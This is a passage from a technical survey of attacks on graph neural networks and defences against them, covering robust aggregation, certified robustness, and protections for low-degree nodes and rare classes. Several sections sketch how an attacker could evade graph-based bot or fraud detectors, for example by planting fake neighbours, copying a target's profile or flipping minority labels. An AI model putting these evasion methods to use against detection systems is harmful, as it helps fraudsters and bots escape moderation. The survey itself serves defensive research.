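Ngo and colleagues exclude attacks tailored to each defence from their benchmark because, they argue, attackers and defenders do not know each other's methods in practice. They did test a version of PR-BCD that optimises its changes directly against the defended model, but it made only a marginal difference.

That is weaker evidence for the defences than it seems. A hard cut-off provides no gradient for the edges it deletes, so an attack that only follows gradients can miss changes that would work. The researchers who attacked the seven defences found that replacing or relaxing such steps while planning an attack helps. They also found that changes designed against one defence, especially ProGNN, often worked against others, so an attacker may not need to know which defence is in place.

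Lei and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated GNNGuard by using simple word counts as features. With modern text encoders, it ranked near the top against evasion attacks on edges. But those attacks were designed using a GCN with word-count features, so some of the improvement may come from the mismatch between the attacker's features and the defender's.

Their tests with fake nodes suggest that this mismatch matters. On Cora, with fake text designed for word counts, an undefended GCN was 59.3% accurate and GNNGuard was 67.6% accurate. Switching the defender's encoder to RoBERTa, a language model, helped much more than GNNGuard's filter did, raising accuracy to 85.4% for the GCN and 83.2% for GNNGuard.

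#### Adaptive tests by degree and class

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* included low-degree nodes in its adaptive tests. Its attacks on single nodes used 120 targets per data split, 20 from each of six degree groups, including degrees 1, 2, 3 and 5. When the budget equalled the target's degree, one change flipped the predictions for the same fraction of degree-1 nodes as five changes did for degree-5 nodes. This fits the averaging account and means that low-degree nodes were still easier to attack with a fixed number of changes.

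Whole-graph attacks, by contrast, caused nodes of every degree to be misclassified at similar rates. Both results pool all the models, so they don't show whether Jaccard pruning or GNNGuard in particular protects low-degree nodes against an informed attacker. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Lai and Zhou report adaptive attacks on their own defences.

None of these studies reports an adaptive test on rare classes. Feature checks could be especially weak there, because fraudsters write their own profiles and can make them resemble those of the people they contact. Lei and colleagues found that when an attack changed individual words in the text of Cora's papers, GNNGuard was 49.6% accurate, compared with 57.3% for a plain GCN. With a different encoder, the same altered text did little harm to the GCN, which was 87.4% accurate, but GNNGuard reached only 71.4%. Some of that gap may be ordinary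 error from pruning.

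## Robust averaging and certified guarantees

Robust averaging keeps suspicious edges instead of deleting them, and changes how a node combines its inputs so that a few extreme neighbours can't dominate the result.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance with the breakdown point, the smallest share of false inputs that can push an average arbitrarily far. If a node has $n$ genuine inputs, counting its own features, and an attacker adds $m$ false ones, the false share is $m/(n+m)$. One false input can break a GCN's weighted mean, so its breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible value. The highest possible value is one half, because once the false inputs are as numerous as the genuine ones, it is impossible to tell from the values alone which group is genuine.

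### Medians and trimmed means

The median has a breakdown point of one half. It is the middle value of the sorted inputs, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number. A GNN takes the median separately for each feature. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the sorted inputs from each end and averages the rest.

The median of a node's inputs stays within the range of the genuine values until false edges outnumber the node's real ones. An account with one contact has two genuine inputs, its own and its contact's. After one false edge it has three inputs, and the median stays within the genuine range however extreme the false value is. After two false edges it has four inputs, and if both false values lie on the same side of the genuine ones, one of them is among the middle two. An account with 20 contacts has 21 genuine inputs and can withstand 20 false ones.

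Trimming has a rounding problem in small neighbourhoods. With three inputs, a trimmed mean that drops 30% from each end should drop 0.9 of an input per end, which rounds down to none. The table shows how many false edges push each kind of average below zero in the earlier example, where genuine inputs score +1 and false ones −3.

| Degree | Mean | Trimmed mean (30%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
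| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| 100 | 34 | 68 | 101 |

At degrees 1 and 2, this trimmed mean is no better than an ordinary mean. The median helps at every degree, but it raises the number of edges an attacker needs by only one at degree 1, compared with 13 at degree 20, so low-degree nodes are still the easiest targets.

Chen and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean in 2021, trimming 45% from each end. With that much trimming, the two are identical for up to ten inputs, which covers most nodes in a citation network. They used Nettack to change one to five edges at each of 1,000 random test nodes, and combined the results into a score that gives more weight to attacks that change more edges. Rescaled so that perfect accuracy is 100%, the scores on Cora were 14% for a GCN, 26% for Jaccard pruning and 31% for the median. On Pubmed, they were 8% for the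 GCN and 25% for the median. Clean accuracy barely changed. Even with the median, most targets were misclassified once the attacker could change several edges.

### The soft medoid and soft median

The medoid is the input with the smallest total distance to all the others. Choosing a single input makes training awkward, because most inputs then have no influence on how the model adjusts its weights. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, replaced it with the soft medoid, a weighted average that favours central inputs. It adds up each input's distances to all the others, then gives input $i$ the weight

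$$s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_j - x_i\|\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_j - x_q\|\right)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the average favours the centre. Near zero it gives the medoid, and at very high values it gives the plain mean. (In a GCN, the usual edge weights multiply these.)

For example, a node may have two genuine inputs of +1 and a false one of −3, with $T = 1$. Each genuine input has a total distance of 4 to the other inputs and the false one has 8, so the false input gets less than 1% of the weight and the soft medoid is 0.96. A second false input of −3 makes all four total distances equal. The soft medoid then becomes the plain average, −1, and the node's predicted class flips.

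The soft medoid has a breakdown point of one half at any finite temperature, but this does not ensure robustness to real attacks. The breakdown point concerns infinitely extreme inputs, and real neighbours are never that extreme. At $T = 50$, the guarantee still holds, but in tests by Geisler and colleagues on Cora-ML, the model was practically no more robust than a GCN.

Comparing every pair of inputs is slow in large neighbourhoods. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the soft median, which weights each input by its distance from the feature-by-feature median and so needs only one comparison per input. On a citation graph with 111 million papers, the soft median cut the attack's success rate from around 90% to 30% when the attacker could change a quarter as many edges as the target had. But this test excluded every node with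 fewer than four edges, because a quarter of their edges is less than one whole edge.

### When a bounded average gives the wrong class

A median can stay within the range of the genuine scores and still be on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Suppose a person's profile looks slightly bot-like and scores −0.5, while their only contact scores +1. The average is 0.25, so the model classifies them as a person. Adding a false neighbour that scores even slightly below −0.5 moves the median to −0.5, and the model classifies the person as a bot.

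The median adds little protection when a node's neighbours come from a mix of classes, which is common for nodes in rare classes. In the earlier example of a node with 20 neighbours, 90% of them from its own class, the median raises the number of false edges an attacker needs from 6 to 18. If only half the neighbours belong to the node's class, the number rises from 1 to 2.

The median can also cause errors on clean data. For example, if a rare-class node's own features and one neighbour score +3, and its three other neighbours score −1, the mean is 0.6, which has the correct sign, but the median is −1. Robust averaging limits the influence of a few extreme values, whether they come from an attack or from strongly informative neighbours.

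### RUNG

The soft median and similar methods limit how far each false neighbour can shift the average, but the shifts still add up. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) attribute the collapse of such methods under large attack budgets to this accumulation. Their model, RUNG, gives no weight to a neighbour that differs enough from the node.

RUNG first computes a value for each node from its features alone. It then updates these values over ten rounds of aggregation, giving each edge the weight

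$$w = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $y$ is the difference between the two nodes' current values, scaled by degree, and $\gamma$ is a cut-off. Each round also mixes in the node's original value. A neighbour's pull is roughly its weight times its difference. Under a plain mean, the pull is proportional to $y$, so distant neighbours pull hardest. Under a median-like rule it is constant. In RUNG it is $1 - y/\gamma$, which shrinks to nothing at the cut-off.

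The table gives accuracy in per cent on targeted nodes in Cora-ML under adaptive attacks. The budget is a share of the target's degree.

| | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores edges | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Soft median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
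| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

The soft median's accuracy drops from 46.7% to 8.0% when the attack budget rises from the node's degree to one and a half times the degree. The drop occurs roughly where false inputs start to outnumber genuine ones, as expected from its breakdown point. RUNG's accuracy does not collapse this way, and the next best GNN reached only 40.7% at the largest budget.

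Once the attack budget reaches half the target node's degree, though, RUNG does only about as well as a model that uses node features and ignores the graph. The same happens when the attack targets the whole graph. With 40% of the edges changed, RUNG scored 65.1% and the feature-only model 65.0%. RUNG therefore keeps the benefit of the graph when there is no attack, but under these attacks it protects a low-degree node only as well as the node's own features can classify it.

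Hou and colleagues also examined which edges the attackers chose, and found that attackers had to use false neighbours that differed little from the target when facing RUNG. The main results pool nodes of all degrees and classes, so they don't show whether RUNG closes the gap in robustness between nodes with small and large neighbourhoods.

### What a certificate proves

All these accuracy figures depend on the attack used, and a better attack could lower them. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. It doesn't prove that the prediction is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. A node without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof technique may be too weak to show it.

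The most common technique is randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into a vote:

1. Make thousands of random copies of the graph, deleting each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adding each missing edge with probability $p_+$.
2. Classify the node in every copy.
3. Predict the class that wins the most votes.
4. Calculate the most that an attack within the budget could shift the vote.

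The fourth step works because the original and attacked graphs produce many of the same random copies. Suppose $p_+$ is 0.2 and $p_-$ is 0.6, and an attacker adds one edge. That edge appears in 20% of the copies of the original graph and 40% of the copies of the attacked one. Nothing else about the copies changes, so no kind of copy becomes more than twice as common. If the losing classes had 10% of the votes before, they have at most 20% now. Repeating the calculation for more edges shows that they stay below half until the ninth, so a 90% majority earns a certificate against eight added edges anywhere in the graph. (The vote share is an estimate from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.)

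The target's degree appears nowhere in this calculation. Low-degree nodes get weaker certificates only if their votes are more divided.

### Certificates for low-degree nodes

Geisler and colleagues used randomised smoothing to test the soft medoid. For correctly classified papers in Cora-ML, a smoothed GCN was certified against an average of 0.25 added edges, and their most robust model against 0.89. On Citeseer, the average rose from 0.16 to 0.89. The averages for deleted edges were much higher, at 5.4 for the GCN and 6.3 for the soft medoid on Cora-ML. The extra robustness to edge changes lowered clean accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.3% to 77.0% and made the model less robust to feature changes.

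For low-degree nodes, the reported robustness is up to eight times the GCN's, measured by summing certified accuracy over many budgets. Because the GCN's robustness is so low for these nodes, an eightfold increase may still only protect against changes to one or two edges.

The model that did well on low-degree nodes combined the soft medoid with graph diffusion, which connects each node to others that a random walk would often reach and so gives it more inputs to average. Without diffusion, the soft medoid was poor at separating false inputs from genuine ones when a node had only a few neighbours, and its advantage grew with degree. Diffusion without the soft medoid left the average certificate on Cora-ML at 0.25 edges.

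Newer certificates cover far more edges. The noise is the main obstacle, because with $p_+$ at 0.2, every paper in Cora-ML gains about 560 random neighbours in each copy and loses most of its real ones. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cleans each copy before classifying it, deleting edges between papers with dissimilar features and adding edges between similar ones. It also discards the classifier's low-confidence votes. The table compares this with SparseSmooth, an earlier method that uses the noisy copies as they are.

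| | SparseSmooth, 20 added edges | AuditVotes, no attack | AuditVotes, 20 added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 14.0% | 75.2% | 71.3% |
| Citeseer | 14.7% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| PubMed | Out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% |

These averages imply a minimum certified accuracy for low-degree nodes. In PubMed, 63% of papers have a degree of 2 or less. If the test papers have the same mix of degrees, at least 68% of these low-degree papers were correctly classified with a certificate against 20 added edges, even if they account for every failure. The same reasoning gives at least 45% for Citeseer.

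Twenty edges is ten times the degree of such a paper, so a prediction that can't change after that many additions can depend only a little on the paper's original edges. The identical accuracy with and without an attack on Citeseer and PubMed also suggests this. AuditVotes uses only features to choose which edges to keep, so it may be close to a model that ignores the given graph, which would have a perfect certificate against edge changes. If new edges change the correct label, keeping the same prediction would be over-robustness.

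### Splitting the graph instead of adding noise

GNNCert, another method that Lai and colleagues build on, uses a fixed rule to divide the edges into groups instead of using random copies. It classifies each node once with each group. A false edge falls into only one group, so it can change only one vote per node. With 20 groups on Cora-ML, certified accuracy against seven added or deleted edges was 65.1%, and cleaning the groups with AuditVotes raised it to 74.2%.

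A paper with one citation has that citation in one group and no neighbours in the other 19. In those 19 groups, a GCN predicts the same class each time, based only on the paper's own words. An attacker who changes eight edges can overturn eight of those votes, which leaves 11 against at most nine. So without the extra cleaning step, every degree-1 node has a certificate against eight edge changes, even if the prediction from its features is wrong. A node with 20 edges has about one in each group, and its votes may well disagree. Certificates of this kind can therefore be strongest for the nodes that are easiest to attack in an ordinary GCN, because the method discards most of the information from their neighbours.

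The approach also scales to large graphs. On Amazon2M, a network of 2.4 million products with about 50 edges each, a related method called AGNNCert was 84.2% accurate on the clean graph and had a certified accuracy of 83.4% against 20 edge changes.

Other certificates cover poisoning. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduces PGNNCert, which has two versions, one based on dividing edges and the other on dividing nodes. When each injected node had five edges, the node-based version had higher certified accuracy than all the earlier methods it was compared with, while the edge-based version did worse than one of them. The node-based guarantee holds however many edges each injected node has, which matters on a platform where a fake account can befriend thousands of people. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure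 Poisoning* (2026) addresses false labels as well as false edges.

### Certificates by class

Neither the soft medoid study nor the AuditVotes study reports certificates by class in its main results. Overall certified accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, can completely hide poor results on a rare class. SparseSmooth's 14.0% on Cora-ML is probably an extreme case. Its score was the same at every budget from zero to 20 edges, as it would be if the model put every paper into one class that made up 14% of the test set. Certified accuracy would then be 100% for that class and zero for the other six.

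A class's certified accuracy also can't exceed its recall. For the GCN that Guo and colleagues tested on Cora, the limit is 41% for the small classes.

Smoothing may put rare classes at a further disadvantage. Randomly added edges connect a node to each class in proportion to that class's size, so if a node's class makes up a tenth of the graph, about nine tenths of its random neighbours will come from other classes, even if all its real neighbours share its class. Cleaning the randomised copies of the graph should remove many of these edges, provided the rare class has distinctive features.

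Splitting the data has a different drawback if a method also divides the labelled nodes, as a defence against false labels might. With 20 groups, a class with five labelled nodes is missing from at least 15 of them. The models trained on those groups can't predict the class, so it can never win a majority of the votes.

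## Strengthening low-degree nodes and rare classes

Robust averaging limits the harm that a false neighbour can do, but it gives a node with only one neighbour no extra information. Fang and colleagues designed De2GNN (2025) to protect nodes with at most five edges in attacked graphs by giving them more information. Methods for rare classes also add examples, weight or edges, but most of their designers assumed clean data, and some of these additions can magnify the effect of a false label.

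### Adding neighbours to low-degree nodes

De2GNN works in four steps:

1. It deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, as Jaccard pruning does.
2. It trains a temporary GNN on the remaining graph. If this model is confident enough about a low-degree node's class, De2GNN links the node to the few nodes that the model places in that class with the most confidence.
3. It builds a second graph from features alone, linking each node to the nodes most similar to it. False edges can't affect this graph.
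4. It runs a separate GCN on each graph and combines the results, using weights that it learns for each node.

Fang and colleagues tested it by using Metattack to add 25% false edges before training. The table shows percentage accuracy on nodes of degree 5 or below, without and with the attack.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 83.2 → 44.0 | 70.1 → 47.8 | 85.8 → 57.9 |
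| Jaccard pruning | 84.3 → 71.4 | 70.2 → 69.3 | 85.8 → 82.8 |
| GCN-SVD | 74.1 → 64.1 | 68.4 → 60.2 | 84.3 → 84.0 |
| Median | 84.4 → 58.2 | 71.3 → 56.6 | 83.7 → 50.6 |
| De2GNN | 82.4 → 74.9 | 71.6 → 70.8 | 85.7 → 84.9 |

De2GNN had the highest accuracy under attack on all three graphs. On the clean Cora graph, it was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the GCN and 2 points less accurate than Jaccard pruning. The attack lowered accuracy by about 8 points for De2GNN, 13 for Jaccard pruning and 39 for the GCN.

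On Citeseer, De2GNN beat Jaccard pruning by 1.5 points under attack and by 1.4 points on the clean graph, so almost all of its advantage there comes from making fewer of the errors that occur even without an attack. On Pubmed, it led by 2 points, but only under attack.

Fang and colleagues also removed one part of De2GNN at a time and measured accuracy on the same low-degree nodes under attack. On Cora, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 62.7% without edge deletion and to 71.8% without the added neighbours. Jaccard pruning alone achieves about 71.8%, so the added neighbours seem to account for most of De2GNN's lead on this graph.

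The feature graph made almost no difference on Cora, where accuracy was 74.8% without it, and added about 1 point on the other two datasets. Replacing the learned weights with a simpler way of combining the two graphs lowered accuracy to 69.7%, which is worse than leaving out the feature graph.

### Does De2GNN close the gap between low and high degree?

Low-degree nodes make up most of these graphs, so their accuracy can't differ much from the overall average. On the attacked Cora graph, the GCN was 45.7% accurate on all nodes and 44.0% accurate on low-degree ones. To compare low-degree nodes with the rest, we need the share $s$ of nodes that are in the low-degree group:

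$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{accuracy on all nodes} - \text{accuracy on low-degree nodes}}{1-s}$$

If 80% of the test nodes have at most five edges, the GCN's gap on Cora is about 1 point on the clean graph and 9 points under attack. Under attack, it is about 5 points for Jaccard pruning and 2 for De2GNN. So on Cora the attack did add more error at low degree, and De2GNN removed most of the difference. (These are rough estimates, because they multiply small differences by five.)

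On Pubmed, by contrast, the undefended GCN did better under attack on low-degree nodes (57.9%) than on all nodes (56.5%), although it had done slightly worse on them before the attack. Metattack may have used more of its budget around well-connected nodes. The result shows only that this attack harmed Pubmed's low-degree nodes less, not that they are hard to flip.

### When the added neighbours are wrong

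De2GNN chooses new neighbours using a temporary model trained on the attacked graph. Suppose a person's account and its only contact each score +1, and a false neighbour that scores −3 gets past the similarity check. The average is −1/3, so the model classifies the account as a bot. If the model is confident enough, De2GNN then links the account to other likely bots. Three that score −1 each would lower the average to −0.67. Deleting the false edge would then raise it only to −0.2, and the account would still be classified as a bot.

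When the prediction is right, the benefit is smaller. With three extra neighbours that score +1, it takes two false edges instead of one to flip the account's prediction.

Fang and colleagues tried adding 3, 5, 8 and 10 neighbours and found that adding fewer worked slightly better, possibly because the temporary model makes mistakes. The confidence threshold excludes some of these mistakes, but not those the model makes with high confidence.

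The rule also gives the same new neighbours to every low-degree node that the model assigns to the same class. Cora has seven classes, so with three new neighbours per class, nearly all its low-degree papers would draw their new neighbours from the same 21 papers. An attacker who got a fake node into that set would gain many edges without using any of the attack budget on them. If the model favours large classes, the rule could also connect a low-degree node from a rare class to nodes from a larger one.

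The tests don't show how serious these risks are. Fang and colleagues used only Metattack, which takes no account of the defence, and they report accuracy by degree but not by class.

Tail-GNN, an earlier method for clean graphs, learns from well-connected nodes what information a low-degree node is likely to be missing, then supplies it. Fang and colleagues warn that such methods may not work on an attacked graph, because their designers didn't consider attacks. The Pubmed result illustrates this risk, because the attack did more damage to the well-connected nodes that such a method would learn from.

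### Learned adjustments for vulnerable nodes

Two other methods adjust the features of low-degree nodes instead of giving them new neighbours. Both start with a model already trained on other data or for another task, and keep its weights fixed. They then learn a "prompt", a list of numbers that they add to the features of every node in a chosen group.

Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce ProGAP in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*. They attack a large graph themselves, so they know which edges are false, and train a detector to recognise false edges from the features and surroundings of the two nodes each edge joins. To clean a different graph, ProGAP keeps the detector fixed and learns one prompt related to low degree and another related to dissimilar neighbours. The prompts change the detector's scores, and ProGAP deletes the edges that score badly.

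ProGAP counts a node as low-degree if its degree is below

$$\mu_d - H\sigma_d$$

where $\mu_d$ is the average degree, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the degrees, and $H$ is the average similarity between linked nodes. With an average degree of 4 and a standard deviation of 5, the cut-off is 3 when $H$ is 0.2 but zero when $H$ is 0.8, in which case no node qualifies. The prompt then goes to nodes whose edges lead mostly to low-degree nodes. A new account whose only contact is a celebrity would not receive it, even though the account is an easy target.

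ProGAP was the most accurate defence in 22 of 28 comparisons, four of which involved no attack. After Metattack changed 50% of the edges in CiteSeer, a GCN was 41.2% accurate and the best rival defence was 65.0% accurate. ProGAP reached 69.7% with a detector transferred from PubMed.

Xue and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew the detector, the prompts and the classifier. The table gives percentage accuracy under evasion.

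| | Cora | CiteSeer | CoraML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.0 | 45.4 | 64.8 | 82.4 |
| GNNGuard | 61.5 | 48.0 | 66.5 | Out of memory |
| Soft median with diffusion | 63.2 | 52.9 | 61.2 | Out of memory |
| ProGAP | 71.5 | 66.0 | 73.9 | 84.0 |

This is better evidence than exists for most defences of low-degree nodes, although the attack on PubMed was too weak to do much harm even to the GCN. ProGAP also deletes edges with a hard cut-off, which can prevent a gradient-based attack from finding effective changes.

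Removing the low-degree prompt lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 4.9 points across eight combinations of graph and attack, and by 1.7 points on average. Removing either half of the edge detector lowered it far more. Xue and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the prompt helped low-degree nodes in particular.

*GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar idea with only five or ten labelled nodes per class. It learns separate prompts for low-degree nodes, for nodes unlike their neighbours, and for nodes with an edge that a detector flags as suspicious. A node can receive several prompts.

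With one pre-trained model on Cora and five labels per class, the combination was 62.5% accurate both on the clean graph and after Metattack changed 25% of the edges. The accuracy of a method that gives every node the same prompt fell from 66.7% to 38.8%. The targeted prompts were about 4 points less accurate than this method on clean data but about 24 points more accurate under attack.

However, removing the low-degree prompt raised accuracy in two of eight tests, once by 2.2 points. One reason may be that adding the same numbers to every low-degree node shifts their scores in much the same way. This can correct an error that the whole group shares, but it gives no information about which class an individual node belongs to.

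Song and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't treat vulnerable nodes differently. It trains a model on features alone and uses that model's most confident predictions as extra labels. On graphs that earlier researchers had attacked using knowledge of other defences, such as GNNGuard, this method was 63% to 66% accurate, compared with 46% to 57% for the targeted prompts with the same pre-trained model. Those attacks were not designed against the prompts, so the results don't show what an attacker who knew about the prompts could do.

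### Giving rare classes more weight

The simplest correction for a rare class is to make each of its labelled nodes count for more in training. If there are $N$ labelled nodes in $C$ classes, and $n_c$ of them are in class $c$, a common choice is to multiply the loss on each node in that class by

$$w_c = \frac{N}{C\,n_c}$$

Every class then has the same total weight. If one class has 50 labels and another has 5, each label in the smaller class counts ten times as much.

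Balanced softmax corrects for class frequency more directly. During training, it adds the logarithm of each class's label count to the model's score for that class, then leaves this term out when making predictions. The model therefore doesn't have to learn the preference for large classes itself.

*Geometric Imbalance* compares these methods on clean graphs where the largest class has 20 times as many labels as the smallest. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average recall across classes, in per cent.

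| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Amazon-Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.2 | 35.3 | 61.1 | 72.3 |
| Reweighting | 57.5 | 37.0 | 66.5 | 72.5 |
| Balanced softmax | 64.1 | 47.3 | 69.7 | 76.9 |

In *Geometric Imbalance in Semi-Supervised Node Classification* (2023), reweighting helped less than balanced softmax on every graph and barely helped on Amazon-Computers. Neither method adds information about the rare class.

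Reweighting also gives a false label more weight when it assigns a node to the rare class than when it assigns one to the large class. Suppose one of the five nodes labelled as rare-class actually belongs to the large class. Its label has 1.8% of the total training weight without reweighting and 10% with it. If an attacker instead gives a rare-class node the large class's label, that false label has only about 1% of the weight after reweighting, although the rare class also loses a fifth of its genuine examples.

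In bot detection, reweighting would therefore increase the effect of labelling people as bots and partly limit the effect of labelling bots as people. Outside graph learning, *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (2021) concludes that an attacker who flips labels can do damage more efficiently by targeting minority groups.

### Synthetic nodes can multiply a false example

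Another option is to add examples to the rare class until it is as large as the others. *Dazzle* (2022), a study of imbalanced security data, describes the two basic techniques. One duplicates existing examples, and the other, SMOTE, creates a new example at a random point on the line between an existing example and a similar one from the same class.

GraphSMOTE applies this to graphs. It uses a GNN to turn each node into a list of numbers, $h$, and blends two nodes $i$ and $j$ from the same rare class:

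$$h_{\text{new}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)h_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A second model then predicts which existing nodes the new node should have edges to.

If one of the original examples has a false label, some of the new examples inherit it. Suppose a rare class has five labelled nodes, one with a false label, and the method adds 45 more. Assume each original is equally likely to be the starting point, and that a blend takes half its value from each parent on average. The table shows the expected result.

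| How the method makes new examples | Examples containing part of the false one | False share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Copies an original at random | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Blends it with a random classmate | 19 of 50 | 20% |
| Blends it with its nearest classmate, when the false node is far from the rest | 10 of 50 | 11% |
| Blends it with its nearest classmate, when the false node is nearest to all the rest | 46 of 50 | 47% |

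Copying still leaves a fifth of the class's examples false, but it turns one false example into ten, giving that example the same influence on training as reweighting does. Random blending has the same total effect but spreads it over almost twice as many examples. Most of these look less extreme than the original, which could make them harder to spot.

Blending an example with the nearest one in its class can limit the harm from a false example or make it much worse, depending on where the false example lies. If it is far from the others, it is not the nearest to any of them, so it enters a blend only when the method starts from it. A false example in the middle of a scattered class can end up in every blend. A central example is less extreme, but an attacker who understands the rule could look for one that is both central and misleading.

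Some variants deliberately start from difficult examples. *Dazzle* describes a version of SMOTE that selects only the minority examples a model misclassifies. An example with a false label is likely to be among them. If the false node in the example above were the only misclassified one, all 45 new examples would contain part of it.

An attacker can distort the examples GraphSMOTE generates without changing any labels. GraphSMOTE blends nodes after a GNN has averaged over their neighbours, so one false edge at a labelled rare-class node can distort every new example made from that node.

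None of these studies measures the effect of poisoning a rare class, but two related findings from a privacy study, *SMOTE and Mirrors* (2025), support the argument. It found that attackers can recover real minority records from SMOTE's output, because the artificial records lie on lines between real ones. It also confirmed that SMOTE makes the output more sensitive to individual minority records, which would help an attacker who controls one of them.

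The other finding comes from *GraphIFE* (Zeng, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on Cora and PubMed with an imbalance ratio of 100. Late in training, artificial nodes contributed most of the loss on the rare classes for every method tested except GraphSMOTE. If those nodes are flawed, the few real examples can do little to correct the model. GraphSMOTE avoided this problem but was still much less accurate on rare classes than overall.

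### Adding edges to rare-class nodes

New examples don't help much if the existing ones already look like members of a larger class. GraphSB, by Zhu and colleagues, therefore changes the edges first. If a rare-class node has fewer edges than the average node in the large classes, GraphSB adds enough to reach that average, connecting the node to those within four steps that have the most similar features. For example, if large-class nodes average five edges, a rare-class node with two would get three more.

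GraphSB then spreads weight along longer paths, so that each node also receives information from indirect neighbours, and randomly drops 10% of these connections during training. Finally, it adds artificial nodes by blending each rare-class node with the nearest node of the same class.

GraphSB was 81.4% accurate on a version of Cora where three classes had half as many labels as the rest. Other methods improved by 3.67% on average when combined with both of GraphSB's changes to the graph, the new edges and the spreading of weight. All of these tests used clean graphs.

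In principle, the extra edges could also protect rare-class nodes. In the averaging example, going from two genuine neighbours to five raises the number of false edges needed from two to three. But GraphSB connects nodes with similar features without checking their class. An attacker with a fake account within four steps of the target could copy the target's profile so that GraphSB creates the edge.

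If an attacker instead labels a large-class node as rare-class, GraphSB will treat it as a poorly connected member of the rare class and link it to similar nodes, most of which belong to the large class. The model then learns to associate typical large-class neighbourhoods with the rare class.

### Finding and withstanding false labels

CoLAT, a defence by Bissessur and colleagues, looks for labels that don't fit the neighbouring nodes. It trains a detection model that places linked nodes close together if they have the same label and pushes them apart if they don't. A labelled node that still fits badly with its neighbours gets a high inconsistency score.

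CoLAT changes each of the most suspicious labels to whichever other label least fits the classifier's current predictions, rather than simply correcting it. It then trains the classifier on the result and repeats the process. This is meant to produce a classifier that no longer depends heavily on any small group of labels.

The attacks flipped between 5% and 50% of the labels. With 30% false labels on Cora-ML, an attack that can use any class reduced an undefended GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 35.6%, while CoLAT reached 67.4%. When an attack swapped the same share of labels between two classes, the GCN was 46.3% accurate and CoLAT 53.4%. With 50% false labels, the attack that can use any class left the GCN at 27.6% and CoLAT at 61.1%. CoLAT was also about 1 percentage point more accurate than the GCN on clean labels. But on Citeseer with 20% false labels, CoLAT was 62.0% accurate and a rival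 method 69.8%.

CoLAT's improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from cleaner labels. In one test on Cora-ML with 28 false labels, it restored 10, changed 7 to another wrong class, and made 13 correct labels wrong. This left 31 wrong labels, yet accuracy rose by 12 points. The gains were much smaller when Bissessur and colleagues used the detection model to correct labels only once before training.

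The small citation datasets in these tests had 20 labels per class, so each class could absorb a few mistaken flips, but a class with five labels might not. Rare-class nodes often have many neighbours from other classes, so their genuine labels can look as inconsistent as false ones. CoLAT flips between 3% and 10% of the labels at a time, or 4 to 14 of Cora-ML's 140 training labels. In the worst case, it could flip every label in a five-label class in one round.

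CoLAT had mixed results on Actor, a heterophilous graph where a node's neighbours are weak evidence of its class. It lowered clean accuracy from 29.4% to 27.8%. It helped against the attack that uses any class, raising accuracy from 20.0% to 24.4% with 10% false labels, but not against the two-class attack. Bissessur and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so any harm to individual classes would be hard to see.

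### Tests of imbalance and attack together

*GDeR* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is designed to handle both imbalance and corrupted data, although it classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, instead of nodes. It trains on a changing subset of the graphs, favouring those that the model hasn't learned well and those from small groups, and avoiding likely outliers. These goals can conflict, because a graph from a rare class, like a corrupted one, may be both unfamiliar to the model and unusual.

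In the imbalance test, one class had nine times as many training graphs as the other. On DHFR, a dataset of molecules, GDeR dropped half of the training data and improved the macro F1 score by 4.3%. Macro F1 combines recall with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and gives every class equal weight. Zhang and colleagues also tested GDeR after adding random noise to the node features of some training graphs. It improved accuracy by 3.6% when 5% of the graphs were noisy and by 7.8% when 30% were.

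Random noise is much weaker than an attack that searches for the most harmful change. Removing the part of GDeR that avoids outliers also made no measurable difference to accuracy on a dataset with 5% noisy graphs, which was 77.8% before and 78.0% after. Removing the part that favours small groups lowered accuracy to 75.0%. Zhang and colleagues did not test a training set that was both imbalanced and noisy.

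Several methods for rare classes use "adversarial" training, but the adversary is usually part of the training procedure and does not represent an attacker. RA-GCN trains a second model to weight the training examples so that the classifier can't neglect the rare class. Zeng and colleagues make harmful changes to node features so that the classifier learns to tell rare classes apart. An adversary that gives more weight to misclassified examples could also magnify false labels, for the same reason that starting from misclassified examples does.

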